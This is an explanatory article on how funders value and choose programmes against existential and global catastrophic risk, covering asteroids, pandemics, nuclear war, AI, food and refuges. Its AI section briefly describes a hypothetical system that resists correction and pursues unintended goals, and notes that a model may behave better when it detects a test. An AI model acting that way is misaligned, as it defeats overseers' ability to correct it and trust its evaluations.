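# Funding and evaluating protective programmes against existential risk

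## What a protective programme is and how its value is reckoned

A protective programme is organised, budgeted work meant to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe or the harm it would do. Governments and private foundations pay for such programmes against asteroid impacts, pandemics, nuclear war, the failure of the world's food supply and disasters involving advanced AI. What a programme builds or does, such as a telescope survey, a treaty or a store of grain, is its countermeasure. Costs vary widely. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* lists measures for the United States that range from $80 million a year for the small body that supports the Biological Weapons Convention to $18.4 billion to set up, and $10.4 billion a year to run, a network that would monitor American waterways and sewage for new pathogens.

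Anyone deciding whether to fund such work has to ask how much protection the money buys. The arithmetic is simple and nearly the same for every hazard, but the inputs are hard to determine, starting with what exactly the programme is supposed to prevent.

### Existential risk and global catastrophe

Existential risk is the chance of an event that causes human extinction or permanently destroys humanity's long-term prospects. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts such events into four classes. Humanity may die out, survive but never reach the level of technology open to it, reach that level in a dismal form that nobody can undo, or reach it in a good form but later ruin its prospects. An existential catastrophe could therefore leave billions of people alive. A war that killed most of humanity would not count as one if the survivors' descendants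 rebuilt, even after many thousands of years.

Nobody could check that last condition at the time of the event. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the rival definitions, which differ over whether to judge an event by its eventual outcome or by the prospects it leaves at the time. Under a definition based on prospects, a collapse with an even chance of recovery is a huge loss as soon as it happens, whereas under one based on outcomes it is existential only if recovery never comes.

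A global catastrophe is an event that kills people on a worldwide scale, and it is bad because of how many die. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a web page for a 2008 book of essays, includes a disaster with 10 million deaths, excludes one with 10,000, and deliberately sets no exact threshold between them. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked about nuclear incidents that kill more than 10 million people within five years. They chose a high threshold because nuclear weapons are distinctive in their capacity for mass killing within minutes, and because they thought the worst cases had received too little discussion. Shulman and Thornley set their threshold 500 times higher, at 5 billion deaths. The 1918 influenza and the Second World War each killed more than 10 million people, but no event has ever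 killed more than 5 billion.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people about the same hazard at two levels of harm, and their estimates differed widely. Superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave a median 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. Their median was 0.074% for nuclear weapons causing extinction or leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. Nuclear specialists gave 8% and 0.55%. A funder who used the superforecasters' 4% to value a programme against extinction would overstate its value by a factor of about 54.

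Matching the thresholds does not make two figures comparable, though, because different panels, asked at different times, disagree. The superforecasters whom Williams and colleagues surveyed in 2024 gave a 1% chance of more than 10 million nuclear deaths by 2045. Those in the 2022 tournament had given 1.83% for the deaths of over a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people, by 2050. The 2022 estimate is higher even though it covers a far larger disaster, and the five extra years hardly explain the difference.

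Careful authors can also mix thresholds within one sum. Shulman and Thornley combine forecasts of *existential* catastrophe from AI and from engineered pandemics with a forecast of full-scale nuclear war, and treat the total as the chance of at least 5 billion deaths. They acknowledge that this assumes a full-scale nuclear war would kill that many, and that it leaves out pandemics that would kill 5 billion people without ending humanity's prospects. The assumption pushes the total up and the omission pushes it down, and it is hard to say which has the larger effect.

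### From baseline risk to cost per life

Once the event is fixed, an evaluation multiplies three quantities and sets the result against the cost:

*expected lives saved = baseline risk × share of that risk the programme removes × deaths avoided*

Suppose there is a 1% chance this decade of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people, and a $100 million programme removes one hundredth of that chance.

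| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Baseline risk this decade | 1% |
| Share the programme removes | one hundredth |
| Risk with the programme in place | 0.99% |
| Reduction in risk | 0.01 percentage points, or 1 basis point |
| Deaths if the catastrophe happens | 5 billion |
| Expected lives saved | 500,000 |
| Cost of the programme | $100 million |
| Cost per expected life saved | $200 |

A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, or a chance of 1 in 10,000. The figure of 500,000 comes from imagining 10,000 decades like this one. In 9,900 of them, there is no catastrophe with or without the programme. In 99, the catastrophe happens despite the programme. In the remaining one, the programme prevents it and saves 5 billion lives. The programme saves no one in the other 9,999 decades, so the average is 500,000 lives per decade. This average is an expected value, which is the sum of each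 possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

The same calculation applies to a programme that reduces the harm from a catastrophe but not its probability. A food reserve that cut the death toll from 5 billion to 4.95 billion would have a 1% chance of saving 50 million people, which is again 500,000 expected lives. The two programmes may still differ considerably in value for someone who cares mainly about existential risk, since fewer deaths do not necessarily mean a better chance of recovery.

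The table's reduction of one hundredth is *relative*: it is a share of whatever risk was there to begin with. The basis point is *absolute*. Relative figures travel badly. Lower the baseline from 1% to 0.1% and the same one-hundredth cut is worth a tenth of a basis point, which raises the cost per expected life to $2,000. Williams and colleagues' survey offers a real case. They asked about a secure crisis communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. The median expert thought it would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 25%, the median superforecaster by 15%, which sounds like mild disagreement. But the experts' median baseline was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. Multiplying through gives a cut of about 1.25 percentage points on the experts' figures and 0.15 on the superforecasters', an eightfold gap. (The multiplication is rough, since the middle forecaster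 on one question need not be the middle one on the other.)

The $200 figure can mislead in a similar way, because it is an average for the whole $100 million programme. A funder deciding whether to double the budget needs the *marginal* figure, the return on the additional money. If the next $100 million reduced risk by only half a basis point, because the best work was already under way, the enlarged programme would still average about $267 per expected life, but each expected life saved by the new money would cost $400. Shulman and Thornley value a whole package of American measures against AI, nuclear and biological risks, and they note that the best items in it must do better than the package as a whole. It follows that others must do worse. The marginal figure is also harder to find. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, acknowledged in an early investigation, *Global Catastrophic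 Risks* (2014), that its staff had no strong understanding of how additional money in the field would reduce risk.

### What the money changes

All of this assumes that without the funding there would have been no programme. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened with the funding and what would have happened without it. J-PAL's *Measuring Impact* (2025), training material from a research centre best known for randomised trials of anti-poverty schemes, explains that nobody can observe the alternative, because it never happened, so an evaluator has to construct a stand-in for it.

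The economist Seema Jayachandran compares two charities in the Center for Global Development's *The Case for Counterfactual Thinking in Nonprofit Fundraising* (2025). One beats three qualified rivals to a $2 million government contract. The other persuades a rich donor to give it $1 million instead of spending the money on a bigger yacht. The donation is new money for the cause, whereas a rival would have done much the same work with the contract money. The contract would add more good than the donation only if the winner were at least twice as effective as the next-best bidder.

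In the toy example, suppose there was an even chance that a government would have paid for the same programme anyway. The private funder's $100 million then accounts for 250,000 expected lives, at $400 each. Strictly, the funder should add back some value for whatever the government does with the money it saves.

The crisis network illustrates the same distinction. The median expert gave it a 15% chance of going ahead, and a 25% chance if a nonprofit team had $500 million to push for it. On those figures, the $500 million buys a ten-percentage-point increase in the probability of the network, rather than the network itself. Williams and colleagues similarly asked participants to count only what each policy itself would cause. An arms control agreement between Washington and Moscow might lower a forecaster's estimate of the risk partly because it is a sign that relations have already improved,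 and a programme that helped to draft the treaty should get no credit for that part.

### Which numbers can anyone observe?

The cost is the only input to the $200 figure that will ever appear in accounts, and even that is a projection before the work begins. For their American package, Shulman and Thornley doubled a five-year federal biodefence request of $88.2 billion, added the costs of the pathogen-watching network and the weapons convention, and allowed up to $10 billion each for nuclear and AI measures. The total came to $319.6 billion over a decade, which they rounded up to $400 billion.

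The baseline risk of an existential catastrophe has to be estimated by judgement. *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh published by the Australian Treasury, contrasts this with the risk of a house fire. The annual chance of a house fire is about 1 in 300, based on long runs of data, so an insurer can set a premium and a city can decide how many firefighters to hire. Forecasters have no such data for an event that has never occurred, so they rely on near misses, statistical extrapolation and trends in technology. Bostrom adds that calculations can be wrong even for hazards with good scientific models. If a calculation puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, the chance that it contains a serious mistake is probably much greater, and most of the real risk may come from that possibility.

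Estimates of the death toll combine known population figures with modelling. The number of people who would starve after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, for example, depends on smoke, crops and emergency measures. Shulman and Thornley cite one estimate of 5.5 billion on average. Shulman himself expects fewer, though still billions.

The least certain estimate is how much of the risk a programme removes. Shulman and Thornley assume that their package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. In support, they ask the reader to imagine a vast number of worlds like ours in 2025, varied in proportion to our uncertainty about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think this is a low bar, but admit that a full defence would take more detail than their chapter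 allows. Their own best guess is 0.5 points. Because the benefit is proportional to the reduction in risk, using 0.5 instead of 0.1 would make it five times as large, which matters far more than the $80 billion they added when rounding up the cost.

### Why protection is undersupplied

Governments are not rushing to fund protection from global catastrophe, even though a programme might save lives at $200 each. The usual explanation is that such protection is a global public good. Its supplier cannot exclude anyone, and protecting one country leaves no less protection for the others. Each country therefore pays for its own programme while most of the benefit goes abroad.

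If everyone on Earth faces the same risk and the world holds 9 billion people, about 18,000 of the 500,000 lives the toy programme is expected to save are in the United States, which has 330 million inhabitants. If governments counted only their own citizens, the United States would pay roughly $5,500 per expected life saved, and a country of 10 million people would pay $180,000. Each has reason to wait for another country to pay, and the obvious remedy is to share the cost. Shulman and Thornley describe a $1 trillion measure that, on their cautious assumptions, would be too expensive for the United States alone but worth buying for a coalition that split the cost.

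The problem is worse across generations. Bostrom observes that even a world government would capture only a small part of the benefit, because so much of it would go to people not yet born. They might gladly pay for their own existence, but we have no way to trade with them. They also have no vote, and philosophers disagree about how much their interests should count.

Leigh adds that business incentives draw investment towards capabilities rather than safeguards. A firm that builds a more capable AI system or a faster way to make DNA keeps much of the profit, while much of the gain from building a safeguard goes to the firm's rivals.

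Protective programmes are also hard to defend politically. A government that tightens access to dangerous pathogens succeeds when nothing happens, which is hard to campaign on. Electoral terms are also short compared with the time between rare disasters. A risk of 1% a decade is about 0.4% over four years, so a minister who cancelled the toy programme would very probably leave office without seeing the catastrophe. Yet the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) stresses that small yearly probabilities accumulate, so one chance in a thousand each year comes to about 9.5% over a century. Governments have also underprepared for smaller disasters. The Australian Treasury lecture recalls that SARS, H1N1 influenza, MERS, Ebola and Zika were all warnings before 2020, and that many rich countries still met COVID-19 without enough protective equipment or testing capacity.

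These arguments rest on incentives and examples, so they leave unclear how much of the shortfall each cause explains. Free-riding probably explains less of it in large countries than people often suppose. Shulman and Thornley calculate that their $400 billion package would be worth buying for the United States even if it counted only American lives, at the values federal agencies already use for small cuts in the risk of death. If they are right, the US government is passing up a programme worth more to its own citizens than it costs, and invisible success and short electoral terms look like better explanations. But a budget office that did not believe in the 0.1-point cut in risk would also refuse to pay, for a reason unrelated to free-riding or short-sightedness.

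## Choosing a countermeasure

A funder worried about engineered pandemics could pay to keep dangerous DNA away from people who would misuse it, to spot an outbreak in its first weeks, or to make sure that some people survive. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg sort such work into three layers by the stage at which it interrupts a disaster, and humanity dies out only if all three fail in turn. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe happens. Response stops a catastrophe from becoming global. Resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone or leaving survivors who can never rebuild.

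### How the layers combine

The chance *p* that a given hazard causes extinction is then a product:

*p = c × g × e*

Here *c* is the chance that the hazard gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that such a catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. If each is 10%, the chance of extinction is 0.1%, and halving any one of the three halves that chance.

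| | Catastrophe | Global catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Prevention fails half as often | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Response fails half as often | 10% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Resilience fails half as often | 10% | 1% | 0.05% |

This is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise funders to ask which of the three probabilities they can halve the most times, and to ignore how many percentage points each halving removes. If *c* is 50% and *e* is 2%, taking one percentage point off *c* cuts the risk of extinction by a fiftieth, while taking one off *e* cuts it by half.

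Better prevention also averts catastrophes that would have stopped short of extinction, which better resilience mostly does not. A funder who cares chiefly about deaths this century therefore has reason to prefer prevention, even where resilience would reduce the risk of extinction by as much at the same cost.

A probability close to 1 is usually hard to halve. A large asteroid does global damage on impact, so *g* is close to 1, and money is better spent on deflecting the asteroid or securing food. Where every layer has a fair chance of working, the cheapest improvements to any one of them soon run out, so a large budget is best spread across all three. A small budget may run out before the cheap improvements to one layer do, and is then best spent on that layer alone.

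The rule about halving is easy to misapply when the layers can fail from a common cause. Suppose that in 99 cases out of 100 they fail independently, 10% of the time each, but that in the remaining case a breakdown in relations between governments disables all of them. The chance of extinction is then about 1.1%, eleven times what it would be if the layers always failed independently. Halving the ordinary failure rate of one layer would lower the total only to about 1.05%, a reduction of 0.05 percentage points instead of the 0.55 that a funder applying the rule would expect. Halving the chance of the breakdown would lower the total to 0.6%. The formula still holds, because *g* and *e* are conditional on the earlier failures, but *e* is about 55% in this example, and improving the ordinary defence barely lowers it.

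Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such shared causes risk factors. Their smaller-scale example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two airliners collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had sent extra planes to this one, which became so congested that taxiing aircraft were no longer kept off the take-off route. A regional war could similarly disrupt cooperation against pandemics. The paper's calculations omit interactions between the layers, so its case for spreading money across all three is strongest for hazards whose defences have little in common.

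### Asteroids

Asteroid defence is mostly prevention. Telescopes photograph the sky repeatedly, and astronomers calculate the orbit of anything that has moved. They may predict a collision decades ahead, when a small change in the asteroid's speed is enough to make it miss Earth.

NASA's search programme had a budget of $41 million in fiscal 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The larger expense is NEO Surveyor, a $1.6 billion space telescope that will detect asteroids by their heat, including dark ones and those approaching from the direction of the Sun. Congress had set a target of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020, but astronomers had found only about 45% by April 2025. NEO Surveyor must find two-thirds of the potentially hazardous ones within five years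 of starting work, and the goal is 90% within twelve. It must launch by June 2028, though The Space Review reported that it was on course for autumn 2027. NASA (2026) announced in October that the telescope's sunshade was ready.

Deflection is less advanced. In 2022 NASA's DART mission, which cost roughly $325 million, crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 151 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by about 32 minutes. *First Images Reveal Results of NASA's Asteroid-Smashing Mission* (Greenwood, 2026) describes what the European spacecraft Hera found there four years later. One face of Dimorphos had become a crater the size of a stadium, the asteroid was tumbling, and hundreds of boulders were in orbit around the pair. Engineers need to know why the impact pushed Dimorphos as hard as it did before they can predict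 the effect of a similar impact on an asteroid with a different structure.

No spacecraft is ready to follow DART, NASA's test of asteroid deflection. When asteroid 2024 YR4 briefly showed a 3.2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, the warning system worked as intended, and further observations soon ruled the impact out. If they had confirmed it, "we would not have any way to go and deflect it actively right now", Nancy Chabot, who led DART, told a conference (The Washington Times, 2026).

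An asteroid 140 metres across could destroy a city or devastate a region. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, put the threshold for a global catastrophe at about 1.5 kilometres, and astronomers have already located most asteroids of that size. The existential part of the asteroid problem is therefore largely solved, and more funding for the search would mainly protect against regional disasters. Sagan and Ostro estimate, however, that comets may account for as much as a quarter of the serious hazard, and those from the far reaches of the solar system would give only a few months' warning. Neither NEO Surveyor nor a spare DART would do much to protect against these distant comets.

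### Pandemics

The options against pandemics cover more stages. Screening DNA orders is the cheapest form of prevention. A firm that makes DNA to order compares each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and checks who the customer is. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points to low-cost screening tools already on the market. It adds that a legal requirement would change little for firms that supply federally funded researchers, because a May 2025 executive order already requires these firms to screen.

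Many leading American firms screen voluntarily, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) notes, but others do not. In recent tests, several companies in the United States were willing to ship fragments of dangerous viruses to home addresses without asking about the buyer (ARI, 2026). *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) describes a January 2026 bill that would make screening compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton's office lists the DNA manufacturers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies among its backers. Their support makes sense because a firm that screens voluntarily bears a cost that its careless rivals avoid. Screening does not prevent natural outbreaks or leaks from laboratories that already hold a virus. An American law would also not cover foreign suppliers, and laboratories with benchtop DNA printers can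 make DNA without ordering it, which avoids screening unless manufacturers build it into the machines.

Wastewater sequencing is a response measure. Laboratories read the genetic material in sewage and look for sequences that are rapidly becoming more common, so they can detect a pathogen that nobody knew to test for. If infections double every week, detecting an outbreak three weeks earlier means the response begins with an eighth as many cases. The $18.4 billion network on Shulman and Thornley's list comes from the proposal for a Nucleic Acid Observatory, and the pilots now running are far smaller. Even a complete network would only provide a warning, which someone would still have to act on.

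Protective equipment works against almost any airborne pathogen, known or unknown. Reusable rubber respirators seal better than surgical masks and last for years. Supplying 50 million essential workers at $30 each would cost $1.5 billion, excluding replacement filters and storage. Factories already make them, so the obstacle is buying and distributing them before a crisis. They do not protect people who lack them or will not wear them, and people would put them on too late if a pathogen spread for weeks before anyone fell ill.

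Far-ultraviolet lamps, which need no such cooperation, use light with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres to inactivate microbes in the air of occupied rooms. The outermost layers of skin and eye absorb most of this light before it reaches living cells. Equipping a million rooms at $1,000 each would cost $1 billion. The lamps are already on sale and perform well in test chambers, but there is much less evidence that they reduce infections in ordinary buildings. They also produce some ozone, so the rooms need ventilation. They would protect people at home only if households bought them too.

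Vaccines can end a pandemic, but they arrive late. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund, wants to cut that to 100 days, and budgeted $3.5 billion for its work from 2022 to 2026. If infections doubled every week, they would still double 14 times in 100 days, growing from a thousand to about 16 million. Masks and cleaner air would have to slow the spread in the meantime, so they are worth more alongside a vaccine programme than their own record suggests.

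The United States has meanwhile been withdrawing from part of this research. In 2025, the National Institutes of Health terminated grants including a $577 million programme to develop antiviral drugs against the COVID-19 virus and six other types of virus, Scientific American reported. Environmental Health News' *U.S. halts pandemic preparedness research despite virus threats beyond Covid* describes scientists' progress on drugs against Ebola and Nipah, and on vaccines against several coronaviruses at once, before the government ended their funding.

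### Nuclear war

Nuclear war can grow from a single decision to a global catastrophe in less than an hour, which leaves very few chances to stop it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that blocking even one step in such a process would be highly valuable. They also describe two routes to nuclear war. A government might believe missiles are on their way because its warning system is faulty, or a conventional war might escalate until someone uses nuclear weapons deliberately.

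Failsafe reviews address faulty warnings. Independent experts examine a country's weapons, warning systems and chain of command for ways in which an error, an intruder or a cyberattack could lead to a launch. In 1979, for example, a training exercise was fed into the live American warning system and looked for some minutes like a full Soviet attack. A review costs little more than the panel's time, although the repairs it recommends may cost far more. Congress ordered one for the American arsenal in a defence act of December 2021. A review can find faults only in the arsenal it examines, so an American review offers no protection against a false alarm in Moscow or Beijing.

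Crisis hotlines help with both routes, because leaders can use them to explain an accident or to stop an escalation. Washington and Moscow have had one since 1963. For the wider network in Williams and colleagues' survey, the $500 million would pay for campaigning. Building the equipment is easier than getting governments to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. A hotline also does not restrain a leader who understands the situation correctly and wants to attack anyway.

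### Advanced AI

The feared AI disaster is a powerful system that pursues goals its developers did not intend and resists correction. Such a system might look for survivors, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that it could anticipate the survivors' plans. A bunker that would protect people from a virus might fail against a system that knew its location. In the formula, *e* could be close to 1, so nearly all the proposals aim to prevent the disaster or catch it early.

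Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers intend and to detect when the systems do not. They change how they train a model, test it on difficult cases, or study its internal workings. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion allowance for AI covers this work along with every other AI measure. Developers already apply many of the results to their products, but the methods are imperfect, and nobody has shown that they would work on a system far more capable than the people supervising it. Alignment research also cannot stop a developer from ignoring it.

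Outside audits put some pressure on such a developer. Independent evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities or inspect the company's safeguards, which costs little compared with training a leading model. Several organisations already do this work, but they depend on developers for access, and a model that detects a test may behave better during it than afterwards.

Limits on development would go further, for example by capping the computing power that anyone may use for training, or by halting work at a given level of ability until developers could demonstrate adequate safeguards. A government would spend relatively little on inspectors and on tracking specialised chips. The main drawback would be the delay to useful technology, including medical uses, and estimates of that harm vary as widely as opinions about AI. No treaty currently sets such a limit. The usual objection is that a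 limit adopted by one country alone might slow the careful developers and leave the work to others. The strength of that objection depends on how well inspectors could detect cheating.

### Food, refuges and settlement

Soot from burning cities, dust from an asteroid or gases from a huge volcanic eruption could dim the sun and ruin harvests for years. Stored grain would last the world a few months. Resilient foods are meant to make up the shortfall. Some need little or no sunlight, such as sugar from wood and crop waste, or protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas or hydrogen. Others, such as seaweed and hardy crops moved closer to the equator, tolerate dim light and cold. If a solar storm or a severe pandemic shut down electricity and industry instead, farmers would need ways to grow and move food without modern fuel, fertiliser and machinery.

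Advocates have put the cost of the research, planning and pilot plants at around $100 million. People in Asia have long farmed seaweed, some firms sell bacterial protein as animal feed, and a Finnish factory makes it for people. Nobody has tried to expand any of these quickly enough to feed a continent. Survivors would still depend on stored food in the first months, and a war that destroyed the factories or stopped trade would eliminate much of the new supply.

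A refuge is meant only to keep enough people alive to start again. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite a proposal for isolated, self-sufficient underground shelters that would be permanently occupied, so that nobody would have to reach them in time. The United States rebuilt its South Pole research station for roughly $150 million in the 2000s, which gives some idea of the cost, though the station relies on deliveries. Nobody runs a refuge for this purpose today. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also cite the main objection, that a new refuge may add little because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide much of the same protection.

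Choosing a site is difficult. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of how different regions would withstand seven hazards, from nuclear war to pandemics, found no place on Earth that is resilient against all of them. Australia does best, but it would still need continued trade. Isolation and self-sufficiency in food help against many hazards, but the traits that protect a place from the initial impact can conflict with those it needs to recover.

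Stores of seeds and knowledge are much cheaper. Norway built the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which opened in 2008, for about $9 million. Such stores save nobody during a catastrophe, but they can speed up recovery afterwards, though only if survivors can reach them, read the records and grow the seeds.

Settlements on other planets would protect against something no refuge on Earth could survive, such as a poison spread through the whole atmosphere, but they are the furthest from being ready. The International Space Station cost well over $100 billion, normally houses about seven people and would have to be abandoned without supplies from Earth. There is no credible estimate of what a settlement that could outlive Earth would cost. Until a settlement could make its own medicines and electronics, it would fail soon after supplies from Earth stopped.

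### Countermeasures that can add risk

Some protective work can cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. Skeptic retells a story the astronomer Carl Sagan liked to use. The people of Camarina, a Greek city in Sicily, drained a marsh to improve public health, and their enemies then marched across the dry ground and destroyed the city.

In 1994 Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro, a scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, argued that anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could push another one towards it. They mainly considered nuclear explosions near the asteroid's surface, and calculated that a total yield of about 60 megatons could steer one known object into Earth in 2070. Only about one of the hundred or so kilometre-sized asteroids then known would come close enough in a century to be used this way, but a search that catalogued all 2,000 or so might give an attacker a suitable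 one within a few years.

Sagan and Ostro put the odds of discovering a dangerous large asteroid in the 21st century at about 1 in 5,000. A perfect deflection system could therefore reduce the risk over the century by at most 0.02 percentage points, and an equal chance of catastrophic misuse would cancel that benefit. They thought misuse was probably much more likely. They favoured searching for asteroids, which a NASA-led team had estimated would cost $300 million, but wanted to wait to develop a means of deflection until astronomers found a threat. They reasoned that with decades of warning, waiting would do almost no harm and later technology would be cheaper and safer.

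*Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, by the donor-advising charity Founders Pledge, argues that misuse is unlikely because an asteroid makes a poor weapon. It takes months or years to arrive, everyone can see it coming, it works only once, and a large one would ruin the attacker's climate as well as the victim's. Steering an asteroid into Earth is also harder than steering one away, because Earth is a small target. People who want to kill indiscriminately have cheaper options, especially biological weapons.

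The point about cheaper means is the most persuasive, because it applies even to the madmen Sagan and Ostro feared, whom slowness and a ruined climate might not deter. The suggestion that a defender could push the asteroid back is weaker for now, since Chabot's remark about 2024 YR4 implies that nobody has a spacecraft ready to do it. Founders Pledge also concedes that the danger could grow if people settle the solar system, which counts against settlement as a form of protection.

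Both arguments concern asteroids large enough to threaten civilisation. A spacecraft like DART can deflect an asteroid 150 metres wide, and misusing that ability would at worst cause a regional disaster. Astronomers have also shown since 1994 that most large asteroids pose no threat in the coming century, which reduces the natural risk and therefore the benefit of building a system powerful enough to move one. Sagan and Ostro's advice to wait still looks sound for nuclear deflection of large objects. It is less convincing for smaller ones, because warning may come only years ahead and Hera's findings show how much engineers learn from a real test.

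In October 2021 the United States Agency for International Development (USAID) launched DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million project to find animal viruses that might infect people. Washington State University was to lead it and, according to The Lewiston Tribune (2023), collect more than 800,000 samples, mostly from wildlife, in five countries including Kenya, Peru and Vietnam. The project was meant to help health agencies prepare for a virus before it spread. Critics feared that a field worker or laboratory technician would catch one of the viruses and start an outbreak. A public catalogue of the most dangerous viruses might also help someone who wanted to make one of them.

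Two White House biosecurity officials, Jason Matheny and Daniel Gastfriend, privately advised USAID in December 2021 to close the project. The agency promised a safety review, and in July 2023 it told Senate staff that it was shutting the project down. It told the medical journal The BMJ that the decision reflected "the relative risks and impact of our programming", BMJ Group reported that September. Tom Kawula, a supporter of the project who directed the university's school of global health, said that the work could have done a lot of good and had become tangled up in politics. Supporters could also point out that the project aimed to train local scientists, and that people in these countries meet wild animals every day whether or not anyone takes samples.

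The dispute was so hard to settle because the project's risk and benefit were equally uncertain. Suppose the annual chance of a severe natural pandemic is roughly 2%, and the project would have cut it by a twentieth, or 0.1 percentage points. At 160,000 samples a year, the project would have cancelled that benefit if more than one sample in 160 million started a pandemic. No safety record is long enough to show whether the accident rate is above or below that. The benefit might have continued after sampling ended, which would make a higher accident rate tolerable, but if the catalogue of viruses was dangerous, that danger would have lasted too. The size of the benefit was uncertain because the catalogue could prevent pandemics only if someone used it to develop a vaccine or drug, or to change how people handle animals.

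AI safety has a milder version of the problem. Researchers developed training on human ratings partly to make models follow people's intentions, and the method later helped turn language models into popular commercial products. Critics say such work speeds up the development it is supposed to make safe. Its defenders answer that companies would have found the method anyway, and that nobody can learn to control capable systems without working on them.

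### What decides the choice

A countermeasure is more attractive if it protects against several risks. Resilient foods would help after a nuclear war, an eruption or an asteroid impact, while NEO Surveyor helps with asteroids alone. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, finds extinction from natural threats extremely unlikely and the human-made threats much more uncertain. It argues for general resilience on the ground that a civilisation able to handle lesser catastrophes will be better placed to meet a threat it did not foresee. But a narrow measure against the largest risk can do more than a broad one against several small risks. Broad measures can also miss a major risk. Refuges, for example, protect against many threats but might fail against AI.

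When a countermeasure takes effect can matter as much as how far it reduces the risk. Suppose a hazard carries a risk of 0.1% a year for the next 20 years. A countermeasure that halves the risk from the start removes about one percentage point. If it takes ten years to build, it removes about half a point, or almost nothing if most of the danger falls within those ten years. Respirators could be in warehouses within a year or two, whereas NEO Surveyor may not reach its 90% detection goal until about 2040. That delay is tolerable for asteroids, because their risk hardly changes from one century to the next, but a similar delay would be a serious drawback for work on AI, where the hazard is changing from month to month.

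Funders can also test some countermeasures better than others. NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos and measured the change in the asteroid's orbit, and investigators can place fake orders for dangerous sequences with DNA suppliers to see which ones ship them. But nobody can stage a nuclear crisis to find out whether a hotline prevents a war. Even a good test leaves some questions unanswered. DART showed that a spacecraft can move an asteroid, but it did not test whether governments would notice a dangerous one in time and agree to launch.

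Finally, someone else may already be funding a countermeasure. The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget* shows that Congress gave the NEO Surveyor telescope $300 million for fiscal 2026, more than the White House had requested. A private donation to it would therefore add little. Resilient foods have no comparable funder, and a few million dollars could pay for work that would otherwise not happen. These judgements go out of date. A donor who avoided antiviral research in 2024 because the American government was funding it had good reason to reconsider a year later.

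## Turning a campaign into a funded programme

Most countermeasures start with a few people arguing that somebody ought to build them. The argument can be sound and widely accepted and still lead nowhere, because a government or foundation can only pay particular people for particular work. Campaigns that end in a lasting programme have usually put most of these in place:

1. a defined deliverable that an outsider could check, such as a catalogue of 90% of the asteroids above a certain size
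2. a named team that will do the work and answer for it
3. a priced plan with dates
4. a pilot, cheap enough to fund on trust, that tests the plan and corrects the price
5. a first funder, often a private one, who pays before there is much evidence
6. a legal mandate, by which a legislature gives the job to a public agency
7. a recurring budget for staff and upkeep

The order of these steps varies, and a campaign can achieve a late one while still lacking an early one. In the United States, the last two steps are separate decisions. Congress can give an agency a job in one law and leave the funding to another, which it may never pass.

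### A list without budgets

The Lifeboat Foundation stalled early in turning its campaign into a funded programme. Eric Klien, an online dating entrepreneur, founded it in Nevada in 2002 to protect humanity from existential risk. In August 2006 it launched four programmes (BioShield, InfoShield, NanoShield and Space Habitats). It also announced eleven more, including an AntimatterShield, according to KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation announces new existential-risk programs* (2006). Two weeks later the list had grown to 21 and the scientific advisory board to 200 members, according to KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation assembles 200 experts to deal with future existential risks* (2006).

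The Lifeboat Foundation's programmes were documents, which it describes as "outlines for programs that others would implement". It says that it also funds small research grants. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already declined a seat on the board. In *Missing the boat*, Aaronson (2005) doubted that anyone could say with confidence which protective measures would work, given how unlikely the events were, and thought that some might even raise the risk. A funder reading the foundation's list of programmes would also have struggled to tell which would work.

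One item did get a deliverable, a named researcher and a price. NanoShield was meant to defend against microscopic machines that copy themselves by consuming living matter. In *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of “Thermal Censorship”*, Freitas asked for $30,000 over two years to find out whether such machines could exist at all. They would have to build their copies out of diamond, one atom at a time. His earlier calculations suggested that the necessary reactions are very reliable at about 80 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, but compete with other reactions at room temperature. A single misplaced atom can ruin the product, and a microscopic machine has no room for equipment to check each step. If errors were frequent enough, the machines could not reproduce outdoors, and the world would need much less of a shield.

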